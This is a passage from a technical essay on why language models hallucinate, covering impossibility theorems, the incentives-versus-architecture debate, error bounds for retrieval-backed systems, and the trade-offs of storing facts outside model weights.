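Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some family as rows, with a separate row for each stage of a model's training, and list all strings as columns. Then choose f so that it disagrees with the first model about the first string, with the second model about the second string, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

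| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Truth f | no | no | yes |

Suppose the correct answers are given by a function f that differs from model i's output on string i, for every model in a list. Then every model in the list is wrong at least once. If a program can list the models, f is computable, because a program can run model i on string i and return something else. If f instead differs from all of the first i models on string i, every model is wrong about infinitely many strings. The argument also works for a list of one model, so for every computable model there is some f that it gets wrong.

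Some possible model can still get f right, because f is itself computable and a program that computes it makes no errors about it. All current models work within certain time limits, so a single f can be defined to contradict each of them, and they all err on f only because of that definition. The theorem rules out a single model that could learn every possible truth from examples, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about who owns Beats Music.

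The theorem also doesn't prove that a system must make false statements if it can abstain. Because f gives one correct output for every string, "I don't know" counts as an error wherever f gives something else. Under this definition, a system that always abstains is wrong almost everywhere, even though it never states anything false.

A closed domain avoids the theorem in another way. If a system has to answer only a fixed list of a million questions, a table with a million entries can match f on all of them. The diagonal argument can still produce a different ground-truth function that contradicts the table, but the system only has to match f.

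*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models need external aids such as retrieval, because they can't eliminate their own errors. But a model combined with a finite database and a search program is also a computable system, so the theorem applies to it too if it has to answer every question. Moving facts outside the network therefore isn't enough to eliminate errors, unless the system can also refuse to answer or only has to answer a limited set of questions.

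Errors on infinitely many strings can still be extremely rare. For example, a model might be wrong about every string longer than a million characters, but users might never type one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues more generally that enough good training data can make the probability of an error negligible.

### Components that contest the same fact

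Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, studied how a model combines what its parts know. Karpowicz treats inference as an auction in which components, such as attention heads, each hold some knowledge and bid to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

- Each component truthfully reports what it knows.
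- The answer is no more confident than the components' knowledge justifies.
- Every component with relevant knowledge takes part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

The first of the paper's three theorems uses a result from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that if the rules make honesty worthwhile and lead to the best joint decision, the payments between participants can't always add up to zero. In Karpowicz's model, the imbalance represents confidence that no component supplied. It arises only when the components all hold the same fact and compete to assert it. Otherwise, all four properties can coexist.

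A second theorem concerns components that give different probabilities to the token that actually comes next. Suppose one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the model averages them to 0.5. With the usual logarithmic loss, the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69, which is 0.51 lower than the average of the two components' separate losses, 1.20. If both components had given 0.5, the difference would be zero.

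The third theorem applies to a transformer that adds its components' scores before softmax. Here a gap appears even when the components agree, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the model into components.

None of these theorems shows that an answer must be false. Karpowicz notes that a lucky guess can be correct even when its confidence exceeds what the components justify. A system can also give up one of the four properties harmlessly. In one example, a user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries, and the model has information only that they were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement. It can report this and say that it has no information about the outcome. This answer may be less satisfying than an invented agreement, but it contains no fabrication.

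Karpowicz also concludes that a separate check can certify that an answer has support, even though no signal inside the model can certify, in the worst case, that the answer is true. The check needs only the evidence and the answer if someone outside the model decides what counts as evidence. Kalai and Vempala similarly found no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since a system that can detect such errors can discard them. Both arguments make possible a store-relative guarantee, a proof that the output matches the store, whether or not the store is right.

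### Incentives or architecture?

Researchers disagree about why models fabricate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper of the same name, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". It argues that the main obstacle is that developers choose models by accuracy, which discourages them from reducing errors.

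In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues test this with a simple remedy, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all gave fewer wrong answers with the remedy but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who adopted it would fall in an accuracy ranking.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, attribute fabrication to the transformer architecture. They argue that a transformer has no internal way to withhold the next token. It learns which words occur together but has no access to the things those words describe, so a low probability shows that a phrase is unusual, not that the model lacks knowledge. When the training data is sparse, the model generates whatever keeps the text coherent. In their view, "I don't know" is also a learned pattern, so rewards can change how often the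 model produces it but can't teach it to recognize when it is appropriate.

In an earlier paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of asking a model how Aristotle's philosophy was influenced by what he learned from Galileo, who lived about 1,900 years later. The model may explain this supposed influence, even though it often gives the right dates for both men when asked. They accept that the best current models are less likely to make this mistake, but think later training and retrieval only mask the problem.

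Nothing in a transformer guarantees a refusal, but the claim that a model can't tell when to abstain doesn't fit the results for GPT-5-mini. When told to guess, it answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. It had therefore declined mainly the questions it was likely to get wrong.

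Incentives can't provide a guarantee either, because a model that declines more often can still give a wrong answer. The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Ackermann and Emanuilov offer their Licensing Oracle, which checks claims against a graph, as proof that fabrication has an architectural solution. Kalai and colleagues also give an architectural example of a system that never hallucinates, a database that answers the questions it has stored and refuses all others. The two sides disagree mainly about how far better training can reduce errors in a model that writes freely.

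### Adding up the ways to fail

A system with a store can also support a positive result, a limit on how often its claims are false. If the system looks up a claim, finds the right entry, states what the entry contains, and the entry is true, then the claim is true. So every false claim involves at least one of four failures:

- The store is wrong.
- The system reads the wrong entry.
- The answer departs from the entry.
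- The system makes the claim without looking it up.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore,

P(false claim) ≤ P(store wrong) + P(wrong entry) + P(departure) + P(no lookup).

Suppose these failures affect 1%, 5%, 1% and 3% of claims. Then at most

1% + 5% + 1% + 3% = 10%

of claims are false. Unlike HALO's product of miss rates, this sum doesn't require the failures to be independent. Independence would make little difference here anyway, since the chance of at least one failure would be 9.7%.

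The actual rate may be well below 10%, because a failure doesn't always produce a false claim. For example, a model may know a country's capital without looking it up. If two thirds of the claims made without a lookup were true, these claims would add only 1 percentage point to the total instead of 3. But a true claim with no support still counts as a fabrication.

By the same formula, a perfect store would lower the limit only to 9%, whereas halving the rate of wrong retrievals would lower it to 7.5%. A 5% rate is optimistic for many systems, since wrong retrievals accounted for 32 errors in the sample of 100 questions that Co-LMLM answered.

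This method requires the four failure rates to add up to no more than 0.5% per claim if a 20-claim answer is to have at most a 10% chance of containing a false claim.

### Making a failure impossible

If the design of a system makes a failure impossible, its rate is zero for every question. The table shows what that would take.

| Failure | Example rate | How to make it impossible | What users give up |
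|---|---|---|---|
| The store is wrong | 1% | Include only answers that the store itself defines or that a proven program computes | Most facts about the world |
| The system reads the wrong entry | 5% | Have the user supply the complete key | Questions in ordinary language |
| The answer departs from the entry | 1% | Have software copy the entry | Paraphrases, summaries and free inference |
| The system makes a claim without a lookup | 3% | Allow only entries and a fixed refusal in the output | Open conversation and answers to questions outside the store |

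Copying an entry keeps the output from differing from it, but also limits the system to what the entries contain. If one entry names Bob's mother and another gives her birthplace, the system can display both. It can state where Bob's mother was born only if a program combines the entries under a fixed rule, and someone has to show that the rule is valid.

To prevent claims without a lookup, the system must also restrict the text around the entries to wording that someone approved in advance.

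To rule out retrieving the wrong entry, a system could have users choose a company and a relation from menus, with a unique identifier for each company. The store would then check the complete key before returning an entry. Users could no longer ask in ordinary language, and they would still have to pick the company they mean.

A less restrictive way to stop a wrong entry from causing a false claim is for the software to always display the complete entry. Suppose a user asks who owns Beats Music and the system finds the entry for Instagram. Displaying only the object, "Meta", would give a false answer, while the complete entry, "Meta owns Instagram", is true but doesn't answer the question. A language model can therefore choose which entry to show. This lets users ask in their own words, but they are no longer guaranteed a relevant answer.

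A system that outputs only complete entries or a fixed refusal has a store-relative guarantee that every claim it makes is in the store, because the program cannot output anything else. The guarantee holds for every question, including one written to mislead the model, and for any weights in the model that chooses the entry. It assumes that the software works as designed and that the refusal makes no claim about the world. In the example, the limit on false claims falls from 10% to the share that comes from errors in the store.

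That share may not stay at 1%, because a redesign can change which entries the system shows. A system that has to look up every claim, for instance, may use less reliable parts of the store more often. A system can also meet the guarantee without being useful, since refusing every question is enough to meet it.

For most facts about the world, no architecture can guarantee that the facts it stores are true. A company's list of its own prices can define the correct answer, and a calculator can compute one, but who owns Beats Music depends on events outside the system. Someone has to record the owner correctly and update the entry if the company is sold. If 1% of the 54.6 million triples in the LMLM database were false, a system that copied perfectly would reproduce 546,000 false entries word for word.

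## Which knowledge can be stored as separate entries, and what does separation cost?

A system that displays only complete entries can't state anything that nobody has written as an entry. This matters little for birth dates and company owners. But a language model also learns explanations, habits of wording and skills, and most of these don't divide into entries.

### What fits in an entry

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat each piece of knowledge as a triple, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). A birth date suits this form because it belongs to one person, has one value, and stays correct whatever else changes.

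A causal explanation loses much more. For example, the invented sentence "The ferry stopped running in 1963 because the new bridge had taken its passengers, though it still sails when ice closes the bridge" could be stored as the triple (ferry, end of service, 1963). The triple keeps the date but loses the cause, and it is misleading without the exception. An editor could add entries for both, but no entry would show whether the ferry would have kept running if the bridge had charged a toll, because answering that takes general knowledge of how people respond to prices.

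A store could list norms of usage, such as the fact that English speakers say "strong tea" but "heavy rain". But the model would have to query the store almost constantly, because every sentence depends on such norms. Engram does look something up at every token, but not in readable entries. A skill such as addition or summarizing can't be listed at all, because most of the inputs are new.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found signs that models store facts and skills differently. Li cites an estimate that models' general ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months as training methods improve. To test factual knowledge, Li wrote 1,400 questions whose answers can't be deduced, such as the year a museum was founded, and gave them to 100 open-weight models with known release dates. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable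 from zero. The trend in general ability would predict 1.29 points. Li had dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This probably strengthens the link between size and score, but it doesn't obviously explain the lack of improvement over time.

Even in factual writing, most words don't come from stored entries. Crespin and colleagues tested KARLA on paragraphs that a model had written from a knowledge graph, which should suit entries unusually well. The store supplied 22% of the tokens in the general-knowledge paragraphs and 13% in the biomedical ones. Feldman and colleagues' store for Co-LMLM has roughly one entry per 13 tokens of Wikipedia, but only one per 46 tokens of web text. These figures measure text rather than knowledge, and they count repeated facts more than once.

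### How much room facts take up

The main argument for separation is that arbitrary facts take up capacity in a model's weights. To measure how much, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to hold what each model had learned. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when every fact appeared 100 times.

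Real training data also contains a lot of text with few useful facts. When such "junk" made up seven eighths of the tokens, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a special marker, much like a Wikipedia page's web address, cut the loss to a factor of 2.

These rates allow a small storage estimate. A fact with V equally likely values takes log₂ V bits:

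| Attribute in the biographies | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Main subject of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |

That is about 46.6 bits per person, not counting the name. A million people need 23 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 47 million at 1 bit. With the junk and no marker, they would need about 930 million. The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this takes no extra room because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters.

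Estimates of how many parameters a model needs to store real collections of facts vary widely. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Li cites an estimate that storing all the facts in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, would take about a trillion parameters. The two estimates also assume different amounts of repetition. The largest open-weight model in Li's study has 1.6 trillion parameters, so a lack of room is a better argument for separation in small models than in the largest ones.

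Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that memorization has a limit of this kind and that lookup avoids it. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. It needs a different setting for every set of facts it might have to learn, so for N people,

P ≥ (N/b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ,

where Vₐ is the number of possible values for attribute a. With b = 2, this gives the same 23 million parameters for the million biographies.

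The proof for lookup uses a transformer with at most eight layers that copies the name from the question into a query, then copies the returned value into its answer. The transformer's size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. The facts still take up space in the database, where storage is much cheaper. The proof assumes that every question follows a fixed template and that the database always returns the right value, so it does not cover errors in retrieval, which caused most of Co-LMLM's mistakes on PopQA.

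Houliston and colleagues also trained very small models, with up to 600,000 parameters. Without lookup, the models needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact. These facts averaged 7.8 bits, so the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. With lookup, the required size stopped growing at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, the models memorized the database even though they could query it, and when given a new database they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer. Access to a database was therefore not enough to make a model rely on it, a problem that LMLM and Co-LMLM address with masked training.

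### What happens to other abilities

Adding facts to a trained model's weights can damage its existing abilities. Odonnat (2026) reported in a talk that Llama and SmolLM models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters scored lower on HellaSwag after being trained to memorize new facts. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Training the models to look the facts up instead largely preserved their scores and took far fewer training steps.

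Keeping facts out of the weights from the start might also harm a model if it needs those facts to understand language. Feldman and colleagues checked this with five multiple-choice tests of common sense and simple science. The scores below are percentages for models with 360 million parameters, and guessing would average 30.7%.

| Training text | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 41.8 | 40.6 |
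| Web text | 55.0 | 55.1 |

Separation lowered the average score by about a point with Wikipedia and did not lower it with web text. With web text, Co-LMLM scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and 2.3 points lower on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and these differences cancel out in the average. Feldman and colleagues repeated the tests with different example questions but report only one trained model of each kind, so differences of this size may come from chance in training.

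The models are also very small. Co-LMLM has versions with 135 million and 360 million parameters, and the largest model in Li's study is more than 4,000 times the size of the 360-million version. The Wikipedia models scored only about 10 points above chance, so losing all of the ability measured would lower their scores by only about 10 points. None of the five tests requires long reasoning, where a model might depend more on having many facts available at once.

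Engram shows the trade-off more clearly because Cheng and colleagues varied how much of the model was memory. In models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters, they moved some of the parameters that the model stores but doesn't use for a given token from the experts to the lookup table. They kept the total size and the computation per token fixed. The models did best when the table had 20% to 25% of these parameters. In the larger model, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which means that the model gave the correct next token about 1.4% more probability on average. At about 60%, the advantage disappeared, and beyond that the loss was higher than with no table. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime".

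Engram's table also holds common phrases, so this split doesn't measure how much of a model's knowledge is factual. Giving the table a high share does harm because it leaves the model with fewer experts. When Cheng and colleagues added a table without removing anything from the model, the loss kept falling as the table grew, up to about 13 billion extra parameters.

### When one fact depends on another

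Suppose Brown replaces Adams as a country's leader, and an editor changes the entry (country, leader, Adams) to (country, leader, Brown). A system asked for the party of the country's leader can find Brown and then look up Brown's party. But the store may also contain the entry (country, ruling party, Reds), which was true under Adams. Because that entry is a protected unit, it stays the same until someone edits it.

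Crespin and colleagues point out that an edit to KARLA's store takes effect immediately, without retraining. But the edit changes only that entry. If an editor adds Brown as a country's new leader but forgets to delete Adams, KARLA may still return Adams, along with a description that calls him the country's leader.

A store can avoid some separate updates by computing dependent facts instead of storing them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the employer always determines the city where someone works, so a program could derive the city, and changing the employer would update both. Real people often work away from their employer's headquarters, and a political leader may head a coalition or belong to no party. Someone has to write each rule and list such exceptions.

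Earlier tests mostly found that edited weights do no better here, even though they don't keep facts apart. In these tests, researchers edit one fact and then ask about its consequences, known as ripple effects. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) explained why an edit can't determine its own consequences. An edit specifies only that "The country's leader is" should continue with "Brown". Three edited models could all do this perfectly but give different answers when asked for the party of the country's leader. The first names Brown's party, the second names Adams's party and the third answers "Brown". All three fit the edit equally well, so the editing objective gives no reason to prefer the first.

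The outcome then depends on the details of the method. MEMIT writes to the hidden state of the subject, and the change could encode either that the country's leader is Brown or that "Brown" is the answer whenever the country comes up. When Ye and colleagues asked edited models about other attributes of the same subject, the models gave the edited answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. CounterFact's locality test misses this problem because its questions are about other subjects. Lowering one learning rate (the size of the steps in the search for the new value) reduced the problem more than an earlier method designed to prevent it.

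The same editors did much better when Ye and colleagues asked the models multi-step questions as a user would in a chat. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it agreed with the edited fact. MEND, one of the editors in the table, uses a second network to produce the weight changes.

| Editor | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
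| Further training | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

Qwen3.5 edited with ROME reached 81% of its correct answers by stating the edited fact first and then using it to recall the next one, much as a system with a store would make two lookups. Most answers got either full marks (57%) or zero (24%). Because the questions led the model through the edited fact, they don't show whether a consequence it had memorized separately, such as the ruling party, would also change.

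Ye and colleagues tested only edits to weights, and Crespin and colleagues replaced all of an entity's facts at once, so neither experiment directly compares editing weights with editing a store. With either approach, the model gets an edit's consequences right only if it works through the steps and each step returns the new fact. People can inspect each step in an edited store to find the outdated entry, but with edited weights they can only ask the model more questions.

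### Inferring facts and inventing them

Unlike separate entries, shared weights also let a model take advantage of correlations between facts. Houliston and colleagues note that real facts are correlated. For example, someone from Japan is more likely to be over 60 than someone from Kenya. In experiments Odonnat presented, models needed fewer parameters to memorize facts when the facts were more correlated. Shared patterns also let a model supply facts it was never given, like the "inferred" facts that remained when NULLs switched off an article.

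The saving can be large. Suppose there are 64 equally common languages, and a person's country predicts their native language 90% of the time, with the exceptions spread evenly over the other 63. Storing each person's language independently takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If the model already knows the country, it needs on average only

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(63/0.1) ≈ 1.1 bits.

Those 1.1 bits record who the exceptions are and which languages they speak. A model without room for them can keep just the rule. Asked about a million people, it would then be right about 900,000 and wrong about 100,000, and its wrong answers would be as fluent as its right ones.

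The same inference produces both the 900,000 correct answers that supporters of shared weights can cite and the 100,000 falsehoods that critics can cite. A store would lack most of those correct answers unless someone had entered them. In both cases, the training data supports the pattern but not the claim about the individual. Birth dates, however, follow hardly any pattern. Someone's country and job are almost no help in predicting the day they were born, so sharing weights saves little space and an inferred date is nearly always wrong.

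A model still applies the rule after the exceptions are moved into a store. If KARLA finds no entry for a person's native language, it will probably give the most common language of that person's country. But KARLA's output distinguishes words from the store from words the model supplied, so software could label the model's words as inferred. An ordinary model produces both remembered and inferred languages from the same weights, and its text doesn't show which are which.
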